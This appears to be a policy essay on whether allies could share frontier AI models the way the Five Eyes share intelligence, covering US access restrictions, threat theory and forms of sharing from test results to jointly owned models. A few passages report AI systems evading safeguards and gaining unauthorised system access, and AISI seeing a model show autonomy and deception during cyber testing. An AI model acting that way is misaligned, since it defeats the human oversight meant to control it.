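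The government's role grew over the summer. In late June, at the government's request, OpenAI released GPT-5.6 to a small group of vetted partners and told officials who the partners were. In July, *The White House is now deciding who gets access* (Constantin, 2026) relayed a CNBC report that Anthropic and OpenAI now needed government approval for their partner lists, through a programme called Gold Eagle. The White House said participation was voluntary, but CNBC's two unnamed sources disagreed. Companies also had reason to doubt it, because Kessler told Congress that month that they knew his bureau had "tools at our disposal" if they did not follow the order's procedure.

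On 4 August the White House presented its framework to leading AI companies, and they agreed to it. Fortune's *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (2026) reported that the White House did not publish the framework, the thresholds that decide which models are covered, or the list of trusted partners. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported that it was unclear whether foreign governments could qualify as trusted partners. An ally that wants early access therefore doesn't know whether it may apply or what it would have to show.

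This arrangement is closer to intelligence sharing than the companies' own programmes were, because officials now help decide who receives something sensitive. But a Five Eyes partner at least knows that it is a member and whom to ask.

### Ukraine's satellite images

Private companies own some intelligence too. American companies operate many of the satellites that photograph battlefields, and the US government buys their images with the right to share them. Ukraine could use commercial images of Russian positions, including some from Maxar, through a US government portal.

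In early March 2025, after Trump and President Volodymyr Zelensky argued in the Oval Office, the United States paused intelligence sharing with Ukraine. It also suspended Ukraine's accounts on the portal. Maxar confirmed the suspension on 7 March and said the government had made the decision. The United States ended the pause on 11 March, when Ukraine agreed to a proposed ceasefire.

The case weakens the contrast between state intelligence and private models. It shows that a government can routinely share a company's product once it has bought the right to do so, an arrangement that might also work for hosted access to a model. It also shows that an ally can lose access to a private product through a political decision in Washington, as one did here 15 months before the same thing happened with AI.

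The control over the images was narrower than the June directive, though. Washington suspended accounts in a programme it was paying for, which did not by itself stop Maxar from selling images to other governments. The directive stopped a company from serving its own customers. American satellite operators also work under federal licences, with published rules on when the government may restrict their images, while frontier model developers have no comparable rules.

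### Why blocking is easier than ordering

Private ownership gives a company much more power to refuse to share a model than to insist on sharing it. The government needed only one letter to stop Anthropic from serving foreigners. Kessler acknowledged that other departments had not reviewed the letter, and the government offered no compensation. Anthropic disagreed with the decision but complied the same day. By contrast, the Pentagon spent months trying to get Anthropic to drop two limits from a contract. It threatened to use the Defense Production Act, punished the company for refusing, and then lost in court.

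Part of the difference is practical. A company obeys a ban by doing less, which officials can easily check. To obey an order to share, it has to deliver the weights and the software to run them, and have its engineers help the ally get the model working. An unwilling company could do this slowly and badly. The government would also need another order for each new version.

The government can still use its power to block to extract cooperation. After the directive, Anthropic promised the government earlier access to new models and computing power for testing them. RUSI concludes that the government can also command what companies offer voluntarily. An administration that wanted to help Australia could hint to a developer that its next release would go more smoothly if Australian agencies got access too. That might well secure hosted access, which the company sells anyway, but it is less likely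 to secure a copy of the weights, because the company would have far more to lose and a stronger reason to go to court. None of the commitments Anthropic announced in June included giving its weights to the American government or an ally.

An ally needs permission from both the company and the US government to receive a frontier model, but only from the government to receive an intelligence report. The government can stop the company from fulfilling a contract with the ally, and a government promise to share the model is of little use if the company won't supply it.

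## Do the allies fear the same thing?

A government that badly wanted an ally to have a frontier model could accept some risk of a leak and press the company to supply it, but it would need a strong motive. The Five Eyes governments had a strong motive to share intelligence during the Cold War because all five believed that the Soviet Union endangered them and that an ill-informed partner made the others less safe. Critics of the analogy argue that AI gives the allies no such motive. Every government worries about AI, but one may worry mostly about China, another about hackers and another about its dependence on Washington.

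### Why a common threat makes sharing easier

The argument relies on balance-of-threat theory, which the political scientist Stephen Walt set out in a 1985 article and then in *The Origins of Alliances* (1987). Walt proposed that states ally against whichever state threatens them most, judging the threat by that state's total power, how near it is, how well it can attack, and how aggressive its intentions seem. An older theory held that states ally against the most powerful state, but Walt pointed out that most industrial countries sided with the United States, the richer superpower, during the Cold War. The Soviet Union was nearer to Western Europe than the United States was, had huge armies in the region, and seemed more hostile.

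Walt tested the theory on Middle Eastern alliances between 1955 and 1979. He found that states usually allied against a threatening power rather than giving in and joining it, and that shared ideology mattered less than leaders claimed.

The theory predicts which side states take. It doesn't predict how much they will give each other once they are on the same side, but a simple model can extend it. Let T be the harm that the owner of a model expects from some threat, and g the fraction of that harm that an ally's copy would prevent. Let p be the chance that the copy leaks to the source of the threat, and l the fraction by which a leak would increase the harm. Finally, d stands for the other costs of sharing, such as the company's lost sales and the owner's lost influence. Sharing benefits the owner if:

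T × g > T × p × l + d

Dividing both sides by T gives:

g > p × l + d/T

As T grows, the last term shrinks, so a frightened government will accept lost sales and influence. But T has no effect on p × l, because a leak to a more dangerous enemy also does more harm. Suppose an ally's copy would prevent 2 percent of the harm and a leak would add 50 percent. If the chance of a leak is 3 percent, the expected added harm is 1.5 percent, and sharing is worthwhile once T is large enough to outweigh d. If the chance is 5 percent, the expected added harm is 2.5 percent, and sharing isn't worthwhile however large T is.

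These numbers are invented, but the pattern fits the events of 1946. Fear of the Soviet Union was a reason to strengthen Britain and also a reason to keep atomic data away from anyone who might lose it. A common enemy therefore does less to justify sharing a dangerous capability than advocates of sharing usually assume.

### Whether the threat created the partnership

The history of the UKUSA Agreement supports only part of the argument. Common enemies did start the cooperation, but those enemies were Germany and Japan. In February 1941, ten months before the United States entered the war, four American codebreakers visited Bletchley Park, the British codebreaking centre, and brought a machine for reading Japanese diplomatic messages. The two countries made a formal agreement on signals intelligence in 1943.

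After Japan surrendered in August 1945, the two governments made their partnership permanent, although a theory based only on threats would predict that it would weaken. They signed the agreement on 5 March 1946, the day Churchill warned in a speech of an "iron curtain" across Europe. President Truman did not promise to help countries resist communism until 1947, the Soviet blockade of Berlin began in 1948, and NATO was founded in 1949.

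The Soviet Union did play a part. British and American codebreakers had begun working together on Soviet ciphers in 1945, so intelligence officials were already treating Moscow as a target while many politicians still hoped for cooperation with it. But the drafters defined a foreign country as any country outside the United States, the British Commonwealth and the British Empire, rather than directing the agreement against a particular enemy. Both sides were also about to lose much of their wartime staff, which made dividing the work attractive. Most likely, Britain and the United States formed the partnership to fight the Axis, kept it in peacetime out of habit and to save resources, and then greatly expanded it because of the Soviet threat.

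The partnership also survived serious quarrels. In October 1956 Britain, France and Israel attacked Egypt after hiding their plan from President Eisenhower. He used Britain's financial weakness to force it to withdraw. Some exchanges about the Middle East stopped for a time, but by most accounts the signals agencies kept trading intercepts. Suez is an imperfect test of whether habit sustained the partnership, because Soviet tanks crushed the Hungarian uprising in the same weeks, making the common threat unusually obvious.

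New Zealand is a better test because its view of the threat did differ from Washington's. In 1985 its government refused a visit from an American warship that might have been carrying nuclear weapons. The United States cut back the intelligence it sent directly to New Zealand and in 1986 suspended its security guarantee. New Zealand nevertheless stayed in the signals network and opened a new interception station at Waihopai in 1989. The partnership also continued after the Soviet Union collapsed in 1991.

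A strong common threat therefore seems to matter most when allies begin sharing something new. Once they have shared staff, stations and routines, they can disagree about the threat for years and still keep sharing. For AI, the Five Eyes countries already have the vetted staff and secure channels, but they have never built or run frontier models together. Routines like the joint British and American test of Kimi K3 in July 2026 could keep AI cooperation going through a quarrel, although that test involved sharing results rather than a closed model.

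### China's use of AI

Fear of China comes closest to the Cold War pattern, and American officials emphasise it most. Jacob Helberg, the under secretary of state who launched Pax Silica, has long warned about the security and economic risks from China, as the Hudson Institute noted when introducing him at an event. On 15 November 2026, ten governments signed the San Francisco Declaration at a retreat Helberg convened. According to Times of Oman's *US, India and 8 other nations sign San Francisco Declaration* (2026), they agreed to protect technologies whose theft or transfer to hostile actors could bring a significant military or intelligence advantage. The definition includes software and knowledge as well as goods, so a frontier model's weights would fit it.

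*Ten Nations Agree to Secure AI Supply Chains* (Bureaucracy Times, 2026) pointed out that the signatories did not name China or specify how they would carry out their commitments. *Japan, U.S., Britain, Others to Boost AI Supply Chain Security* (Jiji Press, 2026) nevertheless described the declaration as drawn up "with China in mind" and as a message before a summit between the two powers four days later. Several signatories, including Singapore and the United Arab Emirates, do a lot of business with China and probably preferred the vaguer wording.

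The membership only partly matches the Five Eyes. The United States, Britain and Australia signed, along with India, Israel, Japan, South Korea, Qatar, Singapore and the United Arab Emirates, but Canada and New Zealand did not. Bean's *The Purpose and Promise of Pax Silica* reports that critics have faulted the wider initiative for leaving out Canada, although it had grown to 24 countries plus the European Union and Taiwan. Washington seems to have chosen partners more for their factories, minerals, money and markets than for their record of keeping secrets.

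The five countries' intelligence agencies agree about China more than their governments do. In October 2023 the heads of their domestic security services appeared together in California and accused China of stealing innovations, including in AI, on an unprecedented scale. Governments also have to think about trade, and China is the largest trading partner of both Australia and New Zealand.

Public opinion differs even more. In 2025 the Pew Research Center asked people in 25 countries, including every Five Eyes member except New Zealand, which country posed the greatest threat to their own. The most common answer was China in the United States (42 percent) and Australia, Russia in Britain, and the United States in Canada (59 percent).

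The poll question was about threats in general, and Canadians were answering after President Trump had imposed tariffs and talked of making Canada an American state. Officials also don't decide which secrets to share based on polls. Still, with Canadians much more worried about the United States than about China, a Canadian prime minister would find it hard to defend large concessions to Washington for the sake of a common front against China.

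### Attacks that use AI

All five governments have signed texts about a different fear, that criminals and hostile states will use AI to attack them. On 22 June 2026, the heads of the Five Eyes cyber security agencies issued a joint statement, *The AI shift in cyber risk*. They expected frontier models to transform both attack and defence within months. They warned that AI was making attacks possible for less skilled people and leaving defenders less time between the discovery of a flaw and its use.

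They proposed ordinary remedies. Organisations should disconnect systems that don't need to be online, install fixes faster, replace unsupported software, limit access and rehearse for breaches. The agencies also urged defenders to use AI themselves. They called their sharing of information about cyber threats critical to collective security, but did not promise to share any models.

They did not name any country either. Computer Weekly connected the warning with concern that China, Russia, Iran and North Korea might quickly catch up with American AI. Officials told Axios that the urgency came partly from the fast progress of Chinese and Japanese models. Japan is an American ally. Its company Sakana AI had launched a system that switches between publicly available models and advertised it as free of the risk of export controls. The agencies' fear is partly about the technology itself, because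 a model that helps attackers is dangerous whether it comes from an ally or an enemy.

The interior and security ministers took a similar view in Sydney in August. Their communiqué, from the Australian Department of Home Affairs, describes AI as amplifying threats from hostile states, such as attacks on critical infrastructure, and as a new tool for terrorists and online fraudsters. Again they named no state. They also compared lessons from each country's AI emergency exercises. Australia's minister, Tony Burke, said the "massive acceleration in the capacity to cause harm" through AI had dominated the talks, according to Deccan Chronicle's *Five Eyes Nations Discuss AI To Combat Terrorism, Organised Crime*. Before the meeting, his New Zealand counterpart, Mark Mitchell, said the countries "face many of the same threats" (New Zealand National Party's *Five Country Ministers meet on security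 challenges* (2026)).

The ministers' attention to AI has varied from year to year. The Five Country Ministerial (2024) put the national security risks of AI first in its communiqué. A year later, the official summary of *Five Country Ministerial 2025* (2025) listed border security, child sexual abuse, terrorism and foreign interference as the main topics, but not AI. AI then dominated the next meeting. Concern that shifts this quickly may not yet be a strong enough basis for commitments that last for decades.

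One advantage of this fear over fear of China is that it does not depend on distance, which matters in Walt's theory. Britain is far from the Taiwan Strait, but a network attacker can reach London, Wellington and Ottawa equally easily. The five countries also use much of the same software, so a flaw that a model finds in one country's systems probably exists in the others'.

### Loss of human control

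Some governments also fear that people will lose control of AI systems. In September 2026, 22 leaders and ministers, including Australia's Anthony Albanese and Canada's Mark Carney, signed *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (President of the Republic of Finland, 2026). They said that capable AI systems had recently got around the safeguards in tests and gained unauthorised access to real systems. They called for mandatory testing before release, shared reporting of serious incidents and an international institution able to verify compliance. No leader from the United States, Britain or New Zealand had signed at that time, though others could still join.

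Canada went further in November. It was the only Five Eyes country among the first six states to sign a declaration in Paris, *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (Prime Minister of Canada, 2026). The signatories committed to a common framework for evaluating frontier models for loss of control and for misuse in cyber attacks and in chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. They also agreed to publish their non-sensitive findings in a standard format. Anthropic, OpenAI and Microsoft signed, but the American government did not.

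A missing signature is weak evidence of what a government fears. Britain was on neither list, but it evidently holds both fears. On 30 November its prime minister, Andy Burnham, said that nations must unite behind the principle that humans always keep control of AI, according to the Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026). He read to a parliamentary committee from a letter AISI had sent him, which committee member Byrne (2026) reproduced in *Today's AI debate with Andy Burnham*. AISI wrote that companies were using AI to build their next models, that this seemed to be speeding up development, and that it was highly uncertain whether "AI could build more capable AI without any human involvement". The Straits Times' *Britain's Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026) reported that Burnham wanted an agreement through the G20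 in 2027 and spoke of evidence that AI had assisted an attack on Britain's work and pensions ministry the week before.

In February 2025 the United States and Britain declined to endorse a statement on inclusive and sustainable AI at a summit in Paris. About 60 governments endorsed it, including Australia, Canada, New Zealand and China. Vice President JD Vance told the summit that he had come to talk about AI's opportunities, not its safety, and warned against heavy regulation. The British government complained that the statement lacked practical detail on global governance and didn't address national security enough. The episode is often cited as proof that the allies disagree, and it does show a real disagreement about regulation. But the two governments' refusal to sign did not mean that they feared the same thing, since the United States objected to too much caution and Britain partly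 to too little attention to danger.

Fear of losing control would be a poor reason to share weights even if all five governments felt it strongly, because a government that thinks a model may escape human control should want fewer copies of it in fewer places. The same fear is a good reason to exchange test results and incident reports, which the signatories in September and November asked for. Those signatories included Bahrain, Kazakhstan and South Africa, so a partnership based on this fear would have quite different members from the Five Eyes.

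### Dependence on the United States

Some allies also fear the United States, which would do most of the sharing. In September 2026 Canada and Australia joined Barbados, Brazil, the European Union, India and Kenya in sponsoring a declaration on international law. *Canada and Six Partners Sign Declaration Backing Multilateralism and International Law* (2026) quotes its warning that "economic interdependence is increasingly used as a source of leverage". The sponsors did not accuse the United States by name, and China also uses trade as leverage. But the June directive had shown how quickly Washington could cut allies off from a model.

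Reactions to American control over AI have mostly been practical. Omran Sharaf, an assistant foreign minister of the United Arab Emirates, told Axios that strategic partners should help set controls rather than have them imposed. A. J. Bhadelia of Cohere, a Canadian AI company, said governments had concluded that they should work with the American system where they could and build around it where they couldn't. Cohere has a commercial interest in governments building around that system.

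Surveys suggest that people can distrust an ally and still rely on it. In the Lowy Institute's 2025 poll, 36 percent of Australians trusted the United States to act responsibly in the world, down 20 points from the year before, but 80 percent still considered the alliance important for Australia's security. Across 25 countries Pew surveyed that year, a median of 53 percent trusted the European Union to regulate AI effectively, compared with 37 percent for the United States and 27 percent for China.

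British ministers had a similar fear in October 1946. When they discussed whether Britain could afford its own plant for making bomb material, Foreign Secretary Ernest Bevin said he did not want any successor to have to put up with the way his American counterpart had just spoken to him. Britain decided to build its own bomb, and kept sharing signals intelligence with the United States throughout. Fear of dependence therefore doesn't have to end a partnership, but it changes what the weaker ally asks for, since only its own model or its own copy of the weights protects it against a cutoff. That fear gives Washington no reason to hand over the weights, because doing so would mean giving up influence to calm an ally's fear of the United States.

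### The quarrels over intelligence in 2025

Allies' distrust of American conduct has already affected intelligence sharing. In October 2025 the heads of the two Dutch intelligence services said they had become more careful about what they shared with the United States. In November CNN reported that Britain had stopped passing on intelligence about suspected drug boats in the Caribbean because it did not want to take part in American strikes it considered illegal. Secretary of State Marco Rubio called the report false. The United States has also restricted sharing; in July 2025, according to CBS News, its director of national intelligence ordered agencies not to share information on the Russia-Ukraine peace talks with foreign partners, including the Five Eyes.

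None of these cases shows the partnership breaking up. The reported British pause covered one subject in one region, and the two countries kept exchanging other intelligence. Britain also opposes drug smuggling, so the disagreement was mainly about what the United States would do with the information. A country that supplies reports or hosted access to a model can respond to such a disagreement by stopping. Nobody can recall weights once they are shared, so allies that shared them would have to trust each other's conduct for years ahead as well as fear the same enemy.

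### What the common fear can support

The 2026 texts show that the allies agree more on some subjects than on others. The table lists the governments that had signed each text when it first appeared.

| Text | Five Eyes governments that signed | Main fear |
|---|---|---|
| Cyber agencies' statement, June | All five | Attacks using AI |
| Five Country Ministerial, August | All five | Hostile states, terrorists and criminals using AI |
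| Call for Control, September | Australia, Canada | Loss of control |
| Declaration on international law, September | Australia, Canada | Coercion, including economic leverage |
| Paris declaration, 9 November | Canada | Misuse and loss of control |
| San Francisco Declaration, 15 November | United States, Britain, Australia | Hostile actors acquiring technology; insecure supply chains |

Only the fear of attacks using AI has produced joint statements from all five allies. That fear is a good reason to exchange warnings, newly found software flaws and test results. It also supports giving allied defenders early hosted access to frontier models, because a flaw that Australia finds and reports may no longer threaten American hospitals. These forms of sharing keep p × l low, since no ally needs a copy of the weights. Transferring weights is much harder to justify on the same grounds, because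 the attackers whom the allies fear include criminals everywhere, and any of them could use a leaked copy.

The shared fear has had limited effect so far, even on access. The cyber agencies issued their warning ten days after the June directive. The first exemptions went to American companies and agencies, although the other four governments would have been obvious candidates if fear of attacks had made allied defence a priority. The August commitment to "timely access" suggests that the fear was having some effect, but the ministers did not guarantee anything.

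A war with China or a devastating attack could make governments much more willing to share. Britain gave away the magnetron while expecting an invasion, and an Australian government at war beside the United States would have a far stronger claim to a model's weights than it has now. It would still have to show that it could keep them from the enemy, and losing them would do more harm in wartime.

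## Which forms of sharing avoid these problems, and what do they cost the recipient?

When the United States sends Britain a report based on satellite pictures, it keeps the satellite. Sharing a model's weights is more like handing over the satellite, because the weights produce the answers. Sending the report is more like sharing something the model has already produced, such as a list of flaws it found in a water company's software.

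People on both sides of the debate tend to overlook the difference between sharing a system and sharing what it produces. Allies already share their most sensitive intelligence, but that doesn't show they could share frontier models, because intelligence is a product and a model is a system that makes products. The Five Eyes precedent can still be useful even if weights are too dangerous to share, because there is much an ally could receive without them.

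Allies sometimes share the systems that collect intelligence. At Pine Gap, in central Australia, the United States and Australia jointly run a ground station for American intelligence satellites. Australians work throughout the station, but the United States owns the satellites. Similar arrangements are possible for AI, giving an ally more than a model's answers but less than ownership of the model.

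### Test results and findings

An ally can benefit from what someone else finds with a model. For example, American officials could run Mythos on software that the United States and Australia both use, then tell Australia which flaws to fix. An ally can also receive findings about a model, such as how often it completes a simulated attack. The joint British and American assessment of Kimi K3 in July is an example.

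In *Which Information should the UK and US AISI share*, Thurnherr (2025) proposed a way for the British and American institutes to decide what to share with their counterparts abroad. An institute would ask whether the information contains company secrets, and whether a leak would help someone misuse a model or build a more capable one. If the answer to both is no, it should share by default. Thurnherr puts testing standards, definitions of an AI incident and testing software in this group. Once a model is on sale, institutes should decide case by case whether to share its test results. Before then, they should by default keep the results from the wider network, though they might still share them with a particular trusted ally. Thurnherr gives model weights the same high protection as these earlier results.

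Intelligence agencies sort their own material in much the same way, and they could also redact what they share here. A tester can report that a model gave useful help with a chemical weapon without revealing which questions drew it out. The tester's methods are more sensitive. Another institute needs them to repeat the test, but anyone who obtained them could misuse the model, and perhaps later models too. Sharing findings without the methods therefore avoids most of the durability problem.

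The recipient largely has to trust the results, because it can't check a test properly without access to the model. Knowing that a model can break into hospital networks also doesn't make any hospital safer until someone repairs its network.

### Hosted access

With hosted access, an ally can ask the model its own questions, which is closer to directing a spy satellite than to reading an intelligence report. The company keeps the weights, but the ally loses access if either the company or the US government ends the service.

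Hatz and Andersson Lipcsey's *Access is Not Safety* reports that Anthropic opened its Project Glasswing to European organisations on 2 June 2026, including NATO and the European Union's cybersecurity agency, ENISA. Ten days later the American directive ended their access. Within a week, more than 100 senior American and allied cyber experts called for an end to the restrictions, according to the German Marshall Fund's *Frontier AI and Cybersecurity*.

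G7 leaders met in Evian, France, from 15 to 17 June. The Jerusalem Post's *G7 leaders discuss plan to grant access to US AI models* reported that several countries' representatives raised the issue of access with US Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick on the sidelines of the opening dinner. Diplomats described a scheme for "trusted partners", which could be countries or companies. According to Al Majalla's *The G7 grapples with the politics of AI access*, French President Emmanuel Macron argued for wider access to Mythos because governments needed it to protect energy, water and health networks. Under the proposed compromise, partners would accept American conditions on how they used the models.

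The summit did not produce such a scheme. iTnews' *G7 leaders vow closer ties on AI* reported that the leaders had only discussed the scheme for trusted partners. In their joint statement, the G7 (2026) leaders asked finance ministers and central bank governors to work on frontier AI, which iTnews reported meant assessing its effects on financial stability, productivity and jobs. Nine days later, the US government granted its first exemptions to American organisations, and the August framework still left it unclear whether foreign governments could be trusted partners.

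Al Majalla objects that such a scheme would rank Western countries by how far Washington trusts them. That is true, but the Five Eyes ranks countries too. The allies' bigger problem in 2026 was that nobody had written down who qualified or how a country could lose its place. The German Marshall Fund proposes a transatlantic working group to settle disputes over export controls before they lead to another cutoff. It points out that Germany, Japan, the Netherlands and South Korea control important parts of the chip supply chain, so Washington needs their help to make any controls work. That would give those countries bargaining power that New Zealand lacks.

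### Testing before release

A government institute that tests a model before release usually has hosted access to it. This access is more sensitive than a customer's because testers may use the model without its safeguards, and they learn what the company is about to sell. Some tests may eventually require more than hosted access. Belfield expects that independent testers will need structured access to models and "perhaps the weights themselves".

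Developers have voluntarily given Britain's AISI this kind of access since soon after the government set it up in 2023. In September 2026, the US Office of the National Cyber Director asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to share new models with AISI until the American government had tested them, according to a Politico report relayed in *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* (Stan, 2026). A British official confirmed the report. Anthropic had already withheld its Mythos 5.1 model from the institute, and *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (Kelly, 2026) noted that this was the second time in a month that the company had not submitted a model.

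The White House wanted to make sure that American systems were secure before partners received the models, according to Deccan Chronicle's *White House Asks OpenAI, Anthropic To Hold Models From British Testers* (2026). *US control of frontier AI looms over NATO summit* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported that Mythos had found flaws in classified American systems within hours during a government test. Such a finding gives a government good reason to repair its systems before more people can use the model. The request was also consistent with the early American preview in the June executive order.

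But British testers were an unlikely source of attacks, and they couldn't lose the weights because they had no copy of them. A senior official told Politico that this had been the policy "with every new frontier model that comes out". That claim is hard to reconcile with the fact that AISI helped test Fable 5's safeguards in June, before the model's launch.

The Americans also stood to lose from the delay, because AISI finds problems that developers need to know about. In July, Mythos 5 behaved alarmingly during cyber testing. Hatz and Andersson Lipcsey report that AISI called this the first time it had seen autonomy and deception risks appear so clearly in the real world without specific prompting. Chatham House's *The US government’s latest U-turn on Anthropic’s Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026) had already warned that restricting foreign safety institutes weakens the evidence everyone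 would need in a crisis.

The administration then changed its mind. On 11 October, 17 days after the request became public, the Telegraph reported that developers could once again give AISI early access, according to The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026). Britain still has no right to test, since developers take part voluntarily and Washington could make the same request about the next model. AISI has no public guarantee like the UKUSA rule on giving notice before withholding a method, although it is probably better placed than any other foreign institute to ask for one.

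### Weights on isolated or sealed machines

A company can also install its model on machines inside an ally's building. If the machines have no connection to outside networks (an air gap), neither the company nor the US government can read the ally's questions or switch the model off remotely. But this arrangement does little to stop the ally's administrators from copying the weights off the disks.

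To prevent that, the owner also has to secure the machines. The weights stay encrypted everywhere except inside the processors, which decrypt them only for software the owner has approved. The owner can also set the decryption key to expire. This protection is hard to make reliable against a government that controls the building and can take the equipment apart. In 2025, academic researchers with physical access defeated protections of this type on Intel and AMD processors, using equipment that cost less than $1,000.

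OpenAI has already let a government laboratory run its weights. In January 2025 it agreed to install one of its reasoning models on Venado, a supercomputer at Los Alamos National Laboratory, which designs nuclear weapons. Scientists from two other national laboratories, Lawrence Livermore and Sandia, were to share it. Los Alamos later moved Venado to a classified network. The agreement shows that a developer will let its weights leave commercial data centres for a customer with armed guards, security-cleared staff and plenty of chips. It is weaker evidence that developers would do the same for allies, because Los Alamos is subject to American law and OpenAI didn't have to export the weights.

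In November 2025, NATO's communications agency signed a contract for an air-gapped version of Google's cloud to support a training and analysis centre in Poland. This is closer to what an ally would need. Google has offered its Gemini models on air-gapped equipment since 2025. A company can therefore sell an ally a closed model that runs with no connection to the company, if the US government allows the export.

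The two countries could also staff the site jointly, as the United States and Australia do at Pine Gap. American guards and engineers could watch the machines, so the owner wouldn't have to rely entirely on the seal. The ally would have to accept foreigners inside one of its most secret facilities, as Australia has for more than half a century. It would also have to pay for the chips and the building, and wait for someone to deliver each new version by hand.

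### Weights handed over outright

An ally that receives the weights with no seal and no expiry date can copy them, retrain them and keep using them whatever the supplier later decides. No American developer is known to have given an allied government a closed frontier model on these terms.

The nearest case is Meta's Llama, a family of open-weight models whose terms of use prohibited military use. In November 2024 Meta made an exception for American national security agencies and their contractors, and soon extended it to the other Five Eyes countries. In 2025 it added several more allies, along with NATO and EU institutions. This is a rare example of a company using the Five Eyes as a list of countries to trust with a model. But anyone could already download Llama, so Meta gave the allies legal permission rather than a capability their enemies lacked.

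Permission can still matter to a government that intends to obey the licence. *A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development* (Abecassis, Barry and colleagues, 2025) warns against building defence plans on models whose owners can legally refuse or revoke their use. An outright transfer should therefore include a permanent licence as well as the weights.

All three differences from intelligence sharing still matter for closed weights. The ally also has to replace the model when it falls behind, so it partly depends on the supplier, much as Britain does for Trident.

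### A model that allies own together

If several governments paid for a model and owned it from the start, no company could refuse to share it with them. Two recent proposals take this approach, one without the United States and the other under US control.

In a blueprint from an Oxford group, Abecassis and colleagues propose that what they call bridge powers pool computing power, researchers and specialised data. These are countries with substantial AI talent and resources, but too little of either to stay at the frontier alone. The project would have a few core facilities rather than one in every country, and members would share the costs and receive licences to the models. They cite Airbus and the physics laboratory CERN as precedents.

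The economic argument is that training a model costs the same however many countries use it, while the cost of running it grows with the number of users. Ten governments that each train a frontier model pay for ten training runs, but together they would need to pay for only one. The paper projects the following costs and warns that the method behind them is unreliable.

| Year | Leading training run | Leading computing cluster |
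|---|---|---|
| 2025 | $0.5 billion | $3 billion |
| 2026 | $1.1 billion | $5.7 billion |
| 2027 | $2.8 billion | $10.8 billion |
| 2028 | $6.6 billion | $20.6 billion |

A project that wanted to stay at the frontier would have to carry out several such runs, along with all the experiments that fail. It would also start far behind the United States, which in October 2025 had computing power equal to 1,079,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips, according to the blueprint. The rest of the G7 together had the equivalent of 79,000. The project would still rely mostly on American chips, so Washington could slow it by restricting exports.

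The paper suggests that talent could make up for some of this. By its count, 87 of the 100 most cited researchers in machine learning come from or work in countries other than the United States and China. But this figure includes people who left those countries years ago for American companies, and a public project would have to persuade them to come back.

Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026) proposes the American-led version. AGI (artificial general intelligence) here means AI that can do essentially all economically useful work more cheaply than people. The note, which Forethought describes as work in progress, models the project on Intelsat. Eleven countries founded Intelsat in 1964 to run communications satellites together. An American company held about 61 percent at first, but the permanent agreement of the 1970s limited any member to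 40 percent of the votes.

The founding members of the new project would be the Five Eyes countries, chosen because they already have ways to share sensitive information, and Germany, Japan, the Netherlands and South Korea, for their place in the chip supply chain. Members would stop training frontier models outside the project and hire one or more companies to develop AI for the project, which would own the results.

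The United States would hold 52 percent of the equity, and the other eight founders would share 15 percent. Another 10 percent would go to countries that kept to the rules, and the remaining 23 percent would be for sale to later members, including companies. The United States could decide ordinary matters alone, but major decisions, such as when to deploy a model or release its weights, would need two-thirds of the votes and the agreement of at least six of the nine founders.

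The requirement for six founders may matter more than it seems to, because companies could buy equity but couldn't vote. If companies bought the whole 23 percent and the project recalculated the votes among the other holders, the United States would have 52 out of 77, or 67.5 percent, just over two-thirds. Only the founder requirement would then stop it from making major decisions alone, and the draft treaty at the end of the note leaves that requirement out.

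Forethought would back up the voting rules with technical safeguards. Half the computing power would be outside the United States, and leaders of all the founding countries would have access to switches that could shut down the data centres. If technically feasible, the project would encrypt the weights and distribute parts among the founders, so that nobody could decrypt them without the consent of six. This works well for a stored file, but the data centre has to decrypt the weights to run the model, and whoever controls the building at that moment may be able to copy them. If any one founder could use the switches alone, each would gain protection against an American takeover but would also depend on the other eight not to misuse them.

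Joint ownership would give members a right to use the model and a say in how developers train it, but it would not make the weights less durable or easier to guard. Forethought concedes that more participants could make security harder than in a purely American project, and that bureaucracy could let competitors get ahead. Hatz and Andersson Lipcsey favour a project without the United States and suggest distributed training, in which data centres in several countries work on the same model. They acknowledge that nobody has yet shown the most attractive techniques working at the scale of the largest models. Distributed training also puts valuable parts of the model, or complete copies, at more sites, which raises the risk of a leak.

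The table shows how far each difference from intelligence sharing still applies.

| Form of sharing | Does a lasting capability leave the owner? | Can a company block it? | How much common fear does it need? | Main cost to the recipient |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Test results and findings | No, except some test methods | Sometimes | Little | Has to trust another country's tests |
| Hosted access | No | Yes | Little | The owner can see queries and end the service |
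| Testing before release | No | Yes | Some | The owner can delay or refuse each test |
| Isolated or sealed machines | Partly, depending on the seal | Yes | A good deal | Chips, a secure site and renewals |
| Weights handed over | Yes | Yes | A great deal | Guarding and replacing an ageing copy |
| Joint ownership | Yes, to all members' sites | No, if the project owns the model | A great deal, for many years | Billions of dollars, and perhaps a weaker model |

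### What GPS and Galileo suggest

An owner feels safer sharing a model it can take back, but the recipient is less safe because it could lose access. An air force that plans its defences around an American model has to consider what happens if the United States withdraws it during a crisis, when the air force would need it most.

Europe faced this problem with satellite navigation, because anyone could use GPS but only the US government controlled it. The US military runs GPS, and until May 2000 it deliberately degraded the civilian signal, so a receiver could be wrong by about 100 metres. American forces used a more accurate encrypted signal, which approved allied forces could also use with keys from the United States.

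European governments decided in March 2002 to build their own system, Galileo, although Paul Wolfowitz, the American deputy defense secretary, had written to their defense ministers a few months earlier to object. The United States worried, among other things, that a planned Galileo signal would overlap with a GPS military signal, so that it couldn't jam Galileo's signal in wartime without disrupting its own. The two sides agreed on compatible signals in 2004. Phones now commonly use both systems, and when Galileo failed for about six days in July 2019, receivers kept working using GPS.

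Gaining independence through Galileo was slow and expensive. Private investors were supposed to pay much of the cost, but that plan collapsed in 2007 and the European Union took over the funding. By 2020 it had budgeted roughly €10 billion for satellite navigation. Galileo's first services began in December 2016, more than 14 years after the decision to build it.

Members of a joint project also risk losing access if they leave. Britain helped pay for Galileo and build its satellites, but lost its place in the system's secure service for governments after voting to leave the European Union. It considered building its own system, at an estimated cost of £3 billion to £5 billion, but dropped the plan in 2020. Members of a jointly owned AI project would be wise to agree in advance on what a departing country may keep.

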